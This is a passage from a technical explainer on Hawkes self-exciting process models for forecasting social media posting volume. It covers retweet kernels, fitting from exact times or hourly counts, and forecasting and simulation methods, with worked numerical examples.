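The flat part has an area of 300 × 0.000649 = 0.195, so about 19% of direct reactions arrive within five minutes. The tail has an area of 0.195/0.242 = 0.805, and the two areas sum to 1, as a probability density requires. The share of direct reactions still to come after s seconds is 0.805 × (s/300)^−0.242. After one hour, s/300 is 12 and this share is 0.805 × 12^−0.242 = 0.44, so 56% of direct reactions have arrived.

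Half of the reactions arrive within 36 minutes. The table compares the retweet density with an exponential density that has the same median.

| Time since the post | Retweet density | Exponential with the same median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 19% | 9% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 69% |
| 6 hours | 71% | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 80% | 100% |
| 1 week | 87% | 100% |

The exponential kernel and this power law would give similar forecasts for the next hour but very different ones for the next day. With the exponential kernel, the posting rate returns to the background rate within hours of a burst, while the power law leaves a fifth of the direct reactions for later days. The power law also makes the average delay infinite, so the median is a better summary of how fast people react. A model with this kernel needs a long record before its first forecast, because last week's posts still affect the posting rate.

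Published constants for this kernel differ, so they are worth checking before use. The *SEISMIC* paper prints 0.000627 for the flat part, which gives a total area of 0.965. The value 0.000649 comes from *TiDeH* (Kobayashi and Lambiotte, 2016), a later model of retweets. The Bogotá paper prints a tail constant about 1.4 million times too small, apparently because of a reversed sign in an exponent, so its formula gives almost no reactions after five minutes.

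The kernel is also based on narrow data, the retweets of 15 tweets by accounts with very large followings. The tweets were hand-picked so that nearly all retweets would be direct responses to the original. According to the paper, reaction times are likely to differ on other networks, and Twitter in 2011 may be a poor guide to X today.

The exponential kernel is much faster to compute than a power law. The combined effect of all past posts decays at one rate, so the program can store it as a single number. When a new post arrives, the program shrinks that number according to the time elapsed and adds the new contribution. With a power law, the program must go back over every earlier post. Each evaluation of the fit then involves about 50 million pairs for 10,000 posts, and about 1.4 trillion for 1.7 million posts. A sum of several exponentials, with half-lives of perhaps five minutes, an hour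 and a day, can approximate a power law over the range that matters while keeping the fast update.

A single exponential is a sensible start for hourly counts, which contain no information about the first five minutes. If activity regularly stays above the forecast for a day or more after bursts, a slower component is worth adding. The daily rhythm should go into the model first, though, because part of an apparent long tail may just be people sleeping, as the replies to midnight items on r/ireland suggest.

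### Marks and the retweet models

*SEISMIC* and *TiDeH*, two early models that follow one tweet and its retweets, both use the follower count as a mark.

In *SEISMIC*, the intensity of retweets at time t is p(t) Σ dᵢ g(t − tᵢ), where dᵢ is the number of followers of the person who posted or retweeted at tᵢ. The factor p(t), the infectiousness, is the probability that a follower who sees the tweet will retweet it. The branching ratio is p times the average number of followers, d̄. If p stays constant from now on, the expected final number of retweets is

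R + p(D − Dₑ)/(1 − p d̄).

R is the number of retweets so far, D is the total number of followers reached, and Dₑ is the part of D that has already had time to react, according to the kernel. The numerator is the expected number of direct retweets still to come, and dividing by 1 − p d̄ includes the retweets they trigger, directly or indirectly, as in the first section.

Suppose a tweet and its 60 retweets reached 100,000 followers, all about an hour ago. Under the kernel, 56% of those followers' reactions should have arrived by now, so Dₑ is 56,000 and p is 60/56,000, or 0.00107. With an average of 500 followers per account, the branching ratio is 0.54. The 44,000 reactions still to come should produce 47 direct retweets, or about 102 including the further retweets they trigger, for a final total of about 162.

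Real tweets lose their appeal as they age, so the method continually re-estimates p from recent retweets and scales the formula down with constants fitted to past tweets. In a test on tweets with at least 50 retweets, the median error was 25% after ten minutes and 15% after an hour, roughly 30% better than the competing methods. The formula gives infinity when p d̄ reaches 1, so the method makes no forecast while a tweet is spreading explosively.

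*SEISMIC* predicts only the final total. *TiDeH* predicts the number of retweets in each coming interval, and for that it needs a formula for the future of p(t). Kobayashi and Lambiotte used a daily wave multiplied by an exponential decline:

p(t) = p₀ [1 − r₀ sin(2π(t + φ₀)/T)] e^(−(t − t₀)/τ),

where T is one day, t₀ is the time of the original tweet, r₀ and φ₀ set the size and timing of the daily wave, and τ sets how fast interest fades. They tested the model on 738 tweets with at least 2,000 retweets each, from the same 2011 data. After one day of observation, the median error over the rest of the week was 1.6 retweets an hour, against 5.6 for a Hawkes process with constant infectiousness. After one hour of observation, the errors were 8.2 and 12.6.

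A tweet observed for less than a day has too little data to fit the daily wave and the decline. The paper therefore estimated the three parameters that describe them from other tweets and fitted only the level p₀ to the new one, which worked even with an hour of data. The same method also helps with topics and accounts.

Both tests used tweets that had already become popular. Only 0.3% of the discussions on r/ireland had 50 or more items, so most posts would not have qualified. The accuracy figures therefore can't be applied to ordinary posts.

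Follower counts are uneven, so the function that converts them into influence matters a great deal. *SEISMIC* and *TiDeH* make influence proportional to the count, so an account with a million followers has 1,000 times the influence of an account with a thousand. Chen and Tan made it proportional to the logarithm of the count, which reduces the ratio to 2. On the data from *SEISMIC*, their model predicted better than both earlier models and needed a shorter observation period than *TiDeH*. Their model also differs in other ways, so the logarithm may not explain all of the improvement. An intermediate choice is a power of the follower count, with an exponent between 0 and 1 that the analyst can estimate from the data.

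### Uneven replies on r/ireland

Many posts draw a lot of replies for reasons that no recorded variable explains. Meagher and Friel handled this on r/ireland by giving each item its own hidden tendency νᵢ, drawn at random from a gamma distribution. The number of direct replies then follows a negative binomial distribution, which has the variance

m + m²/ψ,

where m is the average number of replies and ψ controls the unevenness. A large ψ brings back the Poisson distribution, and a small ψ means that a few items attract most of the replies. Epidemiologists use the same model for superspreading, where a few patients infect most of the others.

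For posts, the fitted values were m = 0.65 and ψ = 1.15, which give a variance of about 1.02, compared with 0.65 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean. An estimated 58% to 62% of posts start no discussion, compared with 52% under the Poisson distribution. The 20% of posts with the highest reply tendency account for about half of the expected replies. Comments drew the same average number of replies, but the replies were spread more evenly (ψ ≈ 7).

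The unevenness clearly improved the fit but did not improve forecasts of discussion size. Meagher and Friel forecast how many items each of 3,716 other discussions would contain after 48 hours. Before any replies had arrived, none of their five models beat a simple benchmark, the spread of discussion sizes in the training data. After two to four hours all five did much better, and the plain Hawkes process did not differ significantly from the versions with a daily rhythm and uneven replies. Even the richest model produced too few discussions of more than about thirty items. Meagher and Friel suspect that these contain long exchanges between two users, which the model doesn't represent.

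These tests concern single discussions, but a forecaster of volume needs the total. If new posts arrive as a Poisson process, the fitted values imply an index of dispersion of about 9.5 for long windows, compared with 8.2 with Poisson replies, so the standard deviation of total volume is only 8% higher. Uneven replies therefore matter much less for a busy board's daily total than for a single discussion, although the true effect on the total is probably larger because of the missing large discussions.

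An item's place in the conversation can also serve as a mark. *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* gives messages that start a conversation a different branching ratio from messages that respond to one. If starters draw K responses on average and responses draw L, the mean rate is

μ[1 + K/(1 − L)].

With K = 0.9, L = 0.4 and a background rate of 4 posts an hour, this gives 10 posts an hour, the same as the running example. The bursts are smaller, so the standard deviation for a full day is about 32 posts, compared with about 38 when every post has a branching ratio of 0.6. Only L has to be below 1 for activity to stay stable, since each conversation has just one starter. On r/ireland, K and L were almost equal, but the average delay was about four hours for replies to posts and three for replies to comments.

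Marks such as follower counts improve a forecast only while their posts are still drawing responses. In the running example, the extra activity from everything posted so far falls below 1% of its current level within six hours, so knowing who posted this morning does almost nothing to improve a forecast for tomorrow. With the 2011 retweet kernel, 29% of direct reactions come after six hours, and a single post by a very large account can still affect volume the next day. For forecasts a day or more ahead, follower counts are worth buying only if responses are that slow.

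## Fitting the model to event times and to hourly counts

The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed posts most probable. This calculation is routine with exact post times, but it can't be done exactly with hourly counts. The choice of approximation can greatly change the estimated branching ratio.

### The likelihood of exact times

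For posts at times t₁, t₂ and so on, in a window from 0 to T, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt,

where the sum runs over the posts and the integral over the whole window. Rizoiu and colleagues derive it by multiplying, post by post, the probability density that the next post arrives exactly when it did. The sum is large when the model has a high intensity at the moments when people posted. The integral is the number of posts the model expects in the window, so raising the intensity everywhere doesn't improve the fit.

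For an exponential kernel, φ(s) = nβe^(−βs), the two parts are

λ(tᵢ) = μ + nβAᵢ,

∫ λ(t) dt = μT + n Σ [1 − e^(−β(T − tᵢ))].

Aᵢ is the sum of e^(−β(tᵢ − tⱼ)) over all posts j before post i. This is the single number that a program can update from post to post. Laub and colleagues credit Ozaki (1979) with the method, and the update is

Aᵢ = e^(−β(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)) × (1 + Aᵢ₋₁), starting from A₁ = 0.

The 1 stands for the previous post. The work grows in proportion to the number of posts, not to its square.

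In the running example, μ is 4, n is 0.6 and β is 2 per hour. If nobody posted for the rest of the hour after the posts at 12:00, 12:05 and 12:10, then A₂ = 0.85 and A₃ = 0.85 × 1.85 = 1.56, and the intensities just before the three posts are 4, 5.02 and 5.88. Their logarithms sum to 4.77. Under the model, the expected total between 12:00 and 13:00 is 5.51 posts, made up of 4 background posts and 1.51 direct responses to the three posts. The log-likelihood is 4.77 − 5.51 = −0.74. An optimiser repeats this calculation with other values of μ, n and β until no change increases the log-likelihood.

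When the baseline rate depends on covariates, μ(tᵢ) replaces μ in the log-likelihood's sum, and the integral of μ(t) from 0 to T replaces μT. If the covariates are constant within each hour, that integral is a sum of hourly values.

The optimiser can still stop at the wrong values because the log-likelihood can have several local maxima. Rizoiu and colleagues advise starting the search from several sets of values and comparing the results. The log-likelihood can also be very flat near its peak, which makes the estimates depend on the starting point. A background rate that is too high and a branching ratio that is too low can give the same average volume as the correct values, so errors in the two estimates often offset each other.

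Some early posts respond to posts from before the record began. In the running example only about three do, which is negligible in four weeks of data. With the 2011 retweet kernel and the same branching ratio, nearly 500 of the 6,720 posts in four weeks would be such responses, and the fit would count many of them as spontaneous. A simple remedy is to let posts from the first week or two contribute to the intensity but leave those weeks out of the likelihood.

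### Speed and software

Most Hawkes models other than the exponential one have no such shortcut, and *Scaling Hawkes Processes* (2026) reports that the computation for the more interesting ones usually grows with the square of the number of events. Extra structure can also slow fitting. Laub and colleagues fitted a plain Hawkes process to a catalogue of Japanese earthquakes in 50 milliseconds, while a model that also used each earthquake's location and magnitude took 2,780 minutes.

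Raza and Smith (2026), in *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes*, spread the exponential recursion over the many processors of a graphics card. Each step of the recursion multiplies the old value by s and adds v, so a step (s₁, v₁) followed by (s₂, v₂) is the same as the single step (s₁s₂, s₂v₁ + v₂). The card can therefore split the record into pieces, combine the steps within each piece in parallel, and then combine the results. This gives the exact likelihood, apart from rounding.

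Their largest data set had 32.7 million posts of popular phrases on 2,494 websites in 2011 and 2012. One pass through it took 48 seconds, so the 1,000 passes of a full fit took about 13 hours. Their free library, HawkesTorch, also handles background rates that vary with time and kernels that are sums of several exponentials. It doesn't handle a true power law, and it has little advantage on short records. An account with 350 posts a week produces about 18,000 a year, and the ordinary recursion processes them almost instantly.

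### Expectation-maximisation and probable parents

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, reaches the same maximum by another route, through the family trees. If the analyst knew which post triggered which, estimation would be simple counting. EM starts with a guess at the parameters and alternates two steps:

1. For each post, compute the probability that it was spontaneous, μ/λ(tᵢ), and the probability that each earlier post j triggered it, φ(tᵢ − tⱼ)/λ(tᵢ).
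2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of posts and re-estimate the parameters from them. The new μ is the number of spontaneous posts per hour, the new n is the number of triggered posts per post, and the new average delay is the weighted average of the gaps between parents and offspring.

In the example, the 12:00 post has no earlier post to respond to, so it counts as fully spontaneous. The 12:05 post is spontaneous with probability 4/5.02, or 80%. The 12:10 post is spontaneous with probability 68%, a response to the 12:05 post with probability 17%, and a response to the 12:00 post with probability 15%. The probabilities add up to 2.48 spontaneous posts and 0.52 triggered ones. The next round would start from a background rate of 2.48 posts an hour, a branching ratio of 0.52/3 = 0.17 and an average delay of 6.4 minutes. A full version also corrects the branching ratio for responses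 that would arrive after 13:00. Three posts are too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for larger datasets.

EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, which makes it stable where the likelihood is flat. It also suits a log-linear background rate, because the second step then becomes an ordinary Poisson regression of the spontaneous fractions on the covariates. Neither EM nor direct maximisation is always better. Laub and colleagues cite a detailed comparison, Lapham (2014), that recommended direct maximisation for its own application. Reddit data show what each comment replies to, so the first step is unnecessary there and counting is enough.

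### Why hourly counts are harder

The likelihood above requires the intensity just before every post, which depends on exact post times. In the running example, if 22 posts all arrived at 12:01, they would add 3.7 posts an hour to the intensity at 13:00, compared with 25.5 if they all arrived at 12:59. The same hourly count can therefore lead to very different forecasts for the next hour.

The probability of the hourly counts alone is an average over every possible arrangement of posts within every hour. This average is easy to compute for a Poisson process, because the arrangement has no effect on later hours, but no formula exists for a Hawkes process, as Chen, Kwan and Stindl (2024) explain in *Estimating the Hawkes process from a discretely observed sample path*. Analysts therefore either switch to a model of the counts or try to recover the continuous-time parameters indirectly.

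### A Hawkes model in discrete time

The simplest option is to write the model for hours instead of moments:

λₜ = μ + n Σ g(k) Nₜ₋ₖ, with the sum running over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here λₜ is the expected count in hour t, Nₜ₋ₖ is the count k hours earlier, and g(k) is the share of direct responses that arrive k hours after the post. The shares sum to 1, so n is still the average number of direct responses to a post. Given the past counts, the count in hour t follows a Poisson distribution with mean λₜ, or a more variable distribution with the same mean. The likelihood is the product of the hourly probabilities, which are easy to compute.

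A geometric kernel, g(k) = (1 − r)r^(k−1), is the discrete counterpart of the exponential kernel. The effect of a post shrinks by the factor r every hour. The formula for λₜ then has a short form. Write out λₜ₋₁ in the same way, multiply it by r and subtract it from λₜ. Every term older than the last hour cancels, which leaves

λₜ = μ(1 − r) + rλₜ₋₁ + n(1 − r)Nₜ₋₁.

Take μ = 4, n = 0.6 and r = 0.5, so that reactions are slower than in the running example. Suppose the model expected 10 posts in the last hour and 22 arrived. The forecast for the next hour is

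4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 22 = 2 + 5 + 6.6 = 13.6 posts.

If the expected 10 posts had arrived, the forecast would have stayed at 10. Each post above the expected number adds 0.3 posts to the next hour's forecast.

This is a count regression. Statisticians have long used the equation

λₜ = c + aλₜ₋₁ + bNₜ₋₁

under the names autoregressive conditional Poisson model and integer-valued GARCH, and work on discrete-time Hawkes processes such as *Stability of discrete-time Hawkes process with inhibition* (2024) cites that literature. The conversion is r = a, μ = c/(1 − a) and n = b/(1 − a). An analyst who runs the regression and gets c = 2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 has fitted a Hawkes model with μ = 4 and n = 0.6. The regression's stability condition, a + b < 1, is the same as n < 1.

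A Hawkes model and a regression with the same lags, covariates and count distribution give identical forecasts, so they differ partly just in how they are written. When studies report different forecasts from the two, the difference must come from other choices, two of which matter a lot.

Many count regressions model the logarithm of the expected count, so past posts multiply each other's effects. With a coefficient of 0.05 per post, an hour with 22 posts triples the next hour's forecast relative to an hour with none, and an hour with 44 posts raises it ninefold. In a Hawkes model the effects add, so twice as many posts have twice the effect. Forecasts from the logarithmic model can grow explosively after a single extreme hour.

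The other choice is how covariates enter the model. When the background rate varies, the constant in the recursion becomes μₜ − rμₜ₋₁. A regression that adds a covariate directly to c leaves out the −rμₜ₋₁ term, so the covariate's effect carries over into later hours. Suppose something adds 10 spontaneous posts in one hour. With the values above, the Hawkes model predicts 3 extra posts in the next hour, all of them responses. The regression predicts 8, of which 5 come from the covariate's carried-over effect. This may suit breaking news, which people keep hearing about, but not a scheduled event that simply ends.

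### Kirchner's autoregression

Matthias Kirchner proved in *Hawkes and INAR(∞) processes* (2015) that every Hawkes process is the limit of a sequence of integer-valued autoregressive (INAR) models as their time step shrinks to zero. These models have immigrants and offspring, as a Hawkes process does, but time moves in steps. Each event produces a Poisson number of offspring one step later, another Poisson number two steps later, and so on. Because sums of independent Poisson numbers are Poisson, this is the discrete-time Hawkes model with Poisson counts.

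The result gives a simple estimator, which Kirchner set out in *An estimation procedure for the Hawkes process* (2015). The analyst regresses each count on the previous p counts by least squares. The coefficient at lag k, divided by the bin width, estimates the height of the kernel at that delay, and the sum of the coefficients estimates the branching ratio. The method assumes nothing about the kernel's shape, so it is a good way to check whether a single exponential is adequate. With hourly counts, the regression needs indicators for the hour of the day, or the daily cycle will show up as a spike in the estimated kernel at 24 hours. The coefficients can be negative or sum to more than 1, and with sparse data the regression may have no unique solution.

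### Reactions faster than the bin

In a discrete model, a post can affect only later bins, so an hourly model cannot represent direct responses that arrive in the same clock hour as the post that triggered them. These make up 57% of direct responses in the running example.

Laub and colleagues give formulas for the mean, variance and covariance of binned counts from a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel. We can use these to find the parameters the discrete model needs to match the mean and the correlations between bins in the running example, whose true branching ratio is 0.6. A maximum-likelihood fit should give similar parameter values.

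| Bin width | Direct responses in the same bin as their parent | Branching ratio in the discrete model | Variance-to-mean ratio of a count, given the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2% | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| 1 hour | 57% | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| 1 day | 98% | 0.02 | 5.97 |

As the bins widen, the discrete model attributes more triggered posts to the background rate. With one-hour bins, that rate is 6 posts instead of 4, and with daily bins the branching ratio captures almost none of the self-excitation. The clustering appears instead as extra variance within each bin, shown in the last column.

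A Poisson distribution for the hourly counts can't reproduce that extra variance. It gives the daily total a standard deviation of about 25 posts, while the true figure is 38. The forecast range is therefore much too narrow, although the average forecast is fine.

The usual replacement is the negative binomial distribution, which described the uneven replies on r/ireland. Here each hour, instead of each item, has its own hidden gamma-distributed factor, which averages 1 and multiplies the expected count. The variance is

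λₜ + λₜ²/ψ.

The hidden factor accounts for same-hour chains of replies and for news that no covariate records. In the running example, ψ would be about 8. For an hour with an expected count of 10, the chance of more than 20 posts is then 2.8%, compared with about 0.16% under a Poisson distribution.

Using continuous-time parameters in a discrete formula can cause large errors. *Spatio-temporal coarse-grained Hawkes processes* (2026) gives the common binned approximation, which multiplies each past count by the kernel's height at the matching delay and by the bin width. For the running example in hourly bins, the multipliers sum to 0.19 instead of 0.6, because the kernel has already fallen by 86% after an hour. The model then predicts an average of 4.9 posts an hour, half the true figure. A discrete model's parameters depend on the bin width used to fit it, so an analyst who changes the bins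 has to refit the model.

X charges the same for counts by the minute as by the hour, so using minute counts is an easy way to reduce the bias. The recursion then needs 525,600 steps for a year of data. With one-minute bins, the bias in the running example almost vanishes, and the counts are close to Poisson. The remaining methods are for analysts who have only coarse counts but still want the continuous-time parameters.

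### Reconstructing the times

Monte Carlo EM fills in the missing post times. In *A Monte Carlo EM Algorithm* (2020), Shlomovich, Adams and colleagues start from a guess at the parameters and generate sets of post times that match the counts. They weight each set by its probability under the model, re-estimate the parameters from the weighted sets, and repeat until the estimates converge.

They tested this on 20 simulated records for each of six parameter sets. Their method's estimates were closer to the true parameter values than those from Kirchner's regression or the binned Poisson likelihood, which holds the intensity constant within each bin. Some of the regression's estimates were wrong by factors of ten.

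Shlomovich, Cohen and Adams (2021), in *A Parameter Estimation Method for Multivariate Aggregated Hawkes Processes*, repeated the comparison with two streams of events that excite each other. The average delay between an event and its direct responses was 0.3 to 0.7 of a bin, so the setting is close to the running example with hourly counts. The table gives the average error of some of the estimates relative to the true value, excluding the most extreme 5% at each end.

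| Parameter | Monte Carlo EM | Kirchner's regression | Binned Poisson likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rate of stream 1 | −0.3% | +81% | +12% |
| Jump in stream 1 after its own event | −0.7% | +2,243% | +7% |
| Jump in stream 1 after an event in stream 2 | −14% | +20,456% | −67% |
| Decay rate of stream 1's effect on itself | +1% | +85% | −27% |

The regression's enormous errors in the jumps come partly from how the test used it. The method estimates the kernel only at delays of one bin or more, but the jump is the kernel's height at zero delay. The test got that height by drawing an exponential curve through the estimated points and extending it back to zero, which turned small errors in the points into huge errors in the jump. Kirchner's method was meant for data that the analyst can divide into bins as narrow as necessary, as the 2021 paper acknowledges.

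Monte Carlo EM did worse in later tests. Chen and colleagues say it is biased because it picks the most probable arrangement of event times in each bin instead of a random one, so the reconstructed records vary less than the real ones could. Lambe, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process*, also found clear bias when they ran it on 500 simulated records. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, in which Monte Carlo EM beat only two rough approximations, because the later tests compared it with more careful methods.

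Chen and colleagues' own method tracks many randomly generated candidate histories, called particles, each a full list of post times that matches the counts so far. For each new hour, the program extends every candidate with random times, weights it by how well it explains the new count, then copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low weights. The average weights give an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, which a standard sampling algorithm uses to explore possible parameter values. Unlike Monte Carlo EM, the method also gives uncertainty ranges. In simulations, its errors were smaller than those of Monte Carlo EM and spectral fitting.

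This method is slow. Lambe and colleagues found that one fit with an exponential kernel took about 30 minutes on 16 processor cores, and estimated that one with a more flexible kernel would take 60 to 80 hours. They therefore trained a neural network to estimate the parameters. For each simulated record, they spread the posts evenly across each bin and fitted an ordinary Hawkes process as if those times were real. The resulting estimates are wrong in a consistent way, so after training on 100,000 simulated examples the network could convert them into good ones. Simulating the examples takes about 20 minutes on the same 16 cores and training takes a few minutes more. Each new estimate then takes microseconds.

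The network was about as accurate as the particle method. Its results also show how coarse bins affect precision. With a two-parameter kernel and about five events per unit of time over 1,000 units, the standard error of the branching ratio was 0.022 from exact times and 0.023 from counts in bins of half a unit. The standard error of the kernel's shape parameter rose from 0.13 to 0.34. The counts therefore keep nearly all the information about how many responses a post gets, but much less about when they arrive. The network also accepts unequal bins and a background rate that varies with time, which a forecaster of hourly posts needs. Lambe and colleagues used the varying background rate to fit a seasonal pattern in weekly Salmonella cases.

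### Spectral fitting

*Spectral Estimation of Hawkes Processes from Count Data* (Cheysson and Lang, 2020) presents a method that doesn't need the missing event times. It breaks the series of counts into regular cycles of every length, from two bins up to the whole record, and measures each cycle's strength. A formula gives the strengths that a Hawkes process with given parameters would produce. In the running example, the slowest cycles are 6.25 times as strong as under a Poisson process, the same factor as for the variance over long windows, and the fastest are hardly stronger. The method picks the parameters whose strengths best match the measured ones, using a criterion that the statistician Peter Whittle introduced in the 1950s. The formula includes responses within the same bin, so wide bins don't bias the estimates the way they bias the discrete model's.

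The method is also fast. Simulating and fitting 1,000 records of 1,000 bins each took about two minutes on a laptop, and the R package hawkesbow is free. In the simulations, the average delay was one unit of time and the true branching ratio was 0.5. With bins of up to one unit, the errors in the estimated branching ratio were about as small as those from exact times. With bins of two units and a short record, the estimates were much worse, especially for the decay rate. Longer records removed much of this extra error.

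The method assumes equal bins and a constant background rate, so it would tend to attribute the strong 24-hour cycle in posting volume to self-excitation. It also needs a kernel whose tail is not too long. For a power law with tail exponent θ = 0.5, the estimates of the background rate and the branching ratio hardly improved with more data, and the 2011 retweet kernel has an even longer tail, with an exponent of 0.242.

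A related proposal, Koyama's coarse-grained Hawkes process, changes the discrete model so that its expected counts match those of the continuous model. According to *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025), this process also requires a constant background rate.

### Fitting the expected intensity

The last approach replaces the random intensity with its average over all possible histories. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (2022) gives the equation for this average, ξ(t):

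ξ(t) = μ + ∫ ξ(s) φ(t − s) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

Because ξ does not depend on which events actually occurred, the counts can be treated as Poisson, with means equal to the area under ξ in each interval. The likelihood is then easy to compute, the intervals can have any length, and the parameters are those of the Hawkes process. The method suits the reposts of a single post, which start at a known time and have an average response with a clear shape over time. The Hawkes intensity process, a model of daily video views, uses the same idea.

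Fitting the average rate works badly for a steady topic or account. Chen and colleagues point out that the average of a stationary process is a constant, μ/(1 − n), so the data determine only that number. A background rate μ of 4 with a branching ratio n of 0.6, a rate of 2 with a ratio of 0.8, and a rate of 10 with no triggering all give an average of 10 and fit equally well. A daily cycle hardly helps, because a slightly later and flatter background rate can produce the same effect as triggering. A sudden outside event, such as a goal in a televised match, does help if its time is known and its direct effect is brief, because the average activity afterwards shows how quickly responses arrive and how many there are.

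## From a fitted model to a forecast

A fitted model gives the current intensity, but a forecast also depends on future posts. With an exponential kernel, a short formula gives the forecast averaged over all the ways those posts could arrive.

Let b be the kernel's decay rate, so that each new post raises the intensity by nb, and let m(s) be the expected rate s hours from now. The part of the rate that earlier posts contribute, m − μ, decays at rate b. Meanwhile new posts arrive at rate m, and each adds nb. With the long-run mean L = μ/(1 − n), this gives

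dm/ds = −b(m − μ) + nbm = −b(1 − n)(m − L).

The gap between the expected rate and L therefore shrinks exponentially. If T is the time of the forecast and λ(T) the intensity at that moment,

m(s) = L + (λ(T) − L) e^(−b(1 − n)s).

Integrating over the next h hours gives the expected count:

Lh + (λ(T) − L) × [1 − e^(−b(1 − n)h)] / [b(1 − n)].

*Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes* (Daw and Pender, 2017) lists both formulas and one for the variance. All three require n to be below 1, because above 1 the exponent is positive and the forecast grows without limit.

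### A burst of 40 posts an hour

With μ = 4 and n = 0.6 as before, but slower responses (b = 1 per hour), a post's effect halves every 42 minutes. The long-run mean is still 10 posts an hour. If a burst has pushed the current rate to 40 posts an hour, the background supplies 4 of that and past posts supply 36, as if 60 posts had just arrived at once. The expected rate s hours ahead is then 10 + 30e^(−0.4s).

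| Hours ahead | Expected rate at that time | Expected posts by then | If the rate were 10 throughout | If the rate stayed at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 34.7 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 82 | 30 | 120 |
| 6 | 12.7 | 128 | 60 | 240 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 194 | 120 | 480 |
| 24 | 10.0 | 315 | 240 | 960 |

Assuming that the current rate will hold gives a fairly accurate forecast for the next hour, but for the next day it gives three times the correct volume. The long-run mean is much closer for the next day, even though it ignores the burst.

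Counting posts by family tree also gives 315. Past posts will draw another 36 direct responses, each starting a family of 2.5 posts on average, for a total of 90. The background will produce 96 spontaneous posts in 24 hours. Their families would total 240 posts, but about 15 of these will arrive after the day ends, leaving 225. The total is 90 + 225 = 315.

With other kernels, the expected count has no such simple formula, but it is easy to bound. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2020) prove in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* that it is at least the expected number of spontaneous posts and direct responses to past posts in the window, and at most that number divided by 1 − n. In the example, the bounds are 132 and 330. They are close together only when n is small.

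### How long a burst stays informative

The excess over the long-run mean halves every 1.7 hours, compared with 42 minutes for the direct effect of a single post, because responses draw further responses. After six hours, 9% of the excess is left. In the thirteenth hour the burst adds about 0.2 posts to the forecast, so from then on the forecast depends almost entirely on the background rate and n. If n were 0.9, with the same b, the excess would take almost seven hours to halve.

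A forecaster should therefore divide effort between estimating the current rate and estimating the background rate according to the horizon. Overestimating the current rate by 10% raises the 24-hour forecast by 10 posts, while overestimating the background rate by 10% raises it by about 21. Over a week, the first error still adds 10 posts, but the second adds about 165 to a forecast of 1,755.

With the exponential kernel, the forecast depends on the posting history only through the current rate, λ(T). Haimovich and colleagues, who worked at Meta, used this to forecast views of individual Facebook posts without storing every view. They suggest approximating the current rate by the number of events in a recent window, which is convenient, but the count lags behind the true rate. In the example, an hour from now the count over the last hour will be about 35 while the true rate will have dropped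 to 30, and using the count as the rate would add about 11 posts to the rest of the forecast. If exact post times are available, the recursion used in fitting gives λ(T) instead.

The forecast depends heavily on how recent the posts are. *Quantifying uncertainty in a predictive model for popularity dynamics* (O'Brien, Aleta and colleagues, 2020) compares two discussions, each with ten posts in its first ten units of time. The posts are evenly spaced in the first discussion, while the second has four of its posts in the last unit. With a branching ratio of 0.8 and an average response delay of three units, the paper's formula gives 6.8 further comments in the next ten units for the first discussion and 10.4 for the second.

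A model of hourly counts behaves the same way, except that the gap to the long-run mean is multiplied by r + n(1 − r) each hour. The discrete example from the previous section (μ = 4, n = 0.6, r = 0.5) gave a forecast of 13.6 posts for the next hour. The multiplier is 0.8, so the forecasts for the following two hours are 12.9 and 12.3.

### One average and many possible days

The expected rate falls smoothly from 40 to 10, but on a real day the rate jumps with every post, and a burst may pick up again or end within the hour.

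The average is enough for someone who only wants a best guess at the count. It can't answer how likely more than 400 posts are, or when the busiest hour will be. Simulation can, and the standard method is thinning. It generates too many candidate posts at a rate that is simple to simulate, then discards some of them at random. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* gives a version that starts from the observed history and allows for covariates:

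1. Compute how much the past posts add to the intensity at time T. In the example this is 36.
2. Set a ceiling B, which is that contribution plus the highest background rate in the forecast period. With a constant background of 4, B is 40.
3. Draw the waiting time to a candidate post from an exponential distribution with mean 1/B, by taking a random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(u)/B.
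4. Move the clock to the candidate and let the contribution of past posts decay to that time. Add the background rate to get the true intensity λ.
5. Keep the candidate with probability λ/B. If it stays, record it as a post and add nb to the intensity.
6. Set a new ceiling and go back to step 3, until the clock passes the end of the forecast period.

Suppose the first random number is 0.30. The candidate post then arrives after −ln(0.30)/40 hours, or 1.8 minutes, when the true intensity is 38.9. The program keeps it with probability 38.9/40 = 97%. If it does, the intensity rises by 0.6 to 39.5, which becomes the next ceiling. If the next candidate comes 3.8 minutes later, at an intensity of 37.3, the program keeps it with probability 37.3/39.5 = 94%. If the program drops it, the intensity doesn't jump, but the next waiting time still starts from the dropped candidate's time, not from the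 last accepted post.

The method works because candidates arrive at the ceiling rate B and a share λ/B of them are kept, so posts arrive at rate λ. It fails if the true intensity ever exceeds B. The tutorial by Rizoiu and colleagues uses the current intensity as the ceiling. This works for a constant background but produces too few posts when the background is rising, as it does every morning. If the background rate is constant within each hour, the program can use that hour's rate in the ceiling. When a candidate falls beyond the end of the hour, the program moves the clock to the boundary and draws again.

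For an exponential kernel, Rizoiu and colleagues describe a faster method that rejects no candidate event times. It draws one waiting time from the background rate and another from the decaying contribution of past posts, then takes the shorter.

A program can also simulate the family trees directly, generation by generation. This method needs no ceiling and suits power-law kernels, but two mistakes are easy to make. The first is to start with an empty history, which leaves out the responses that past posts will still produce inside the forecast window. In the example, this lowers the 24-hour average from 315 to 225. The second is to give offspring only to the immigrants. Laub and colleagues report that the algorithm in their 2015 survey did this, and that the error spread to their own book and to another review. With n = 0.6, a program with this error produces 6.4 posts an hour in the long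 run instead of 10.

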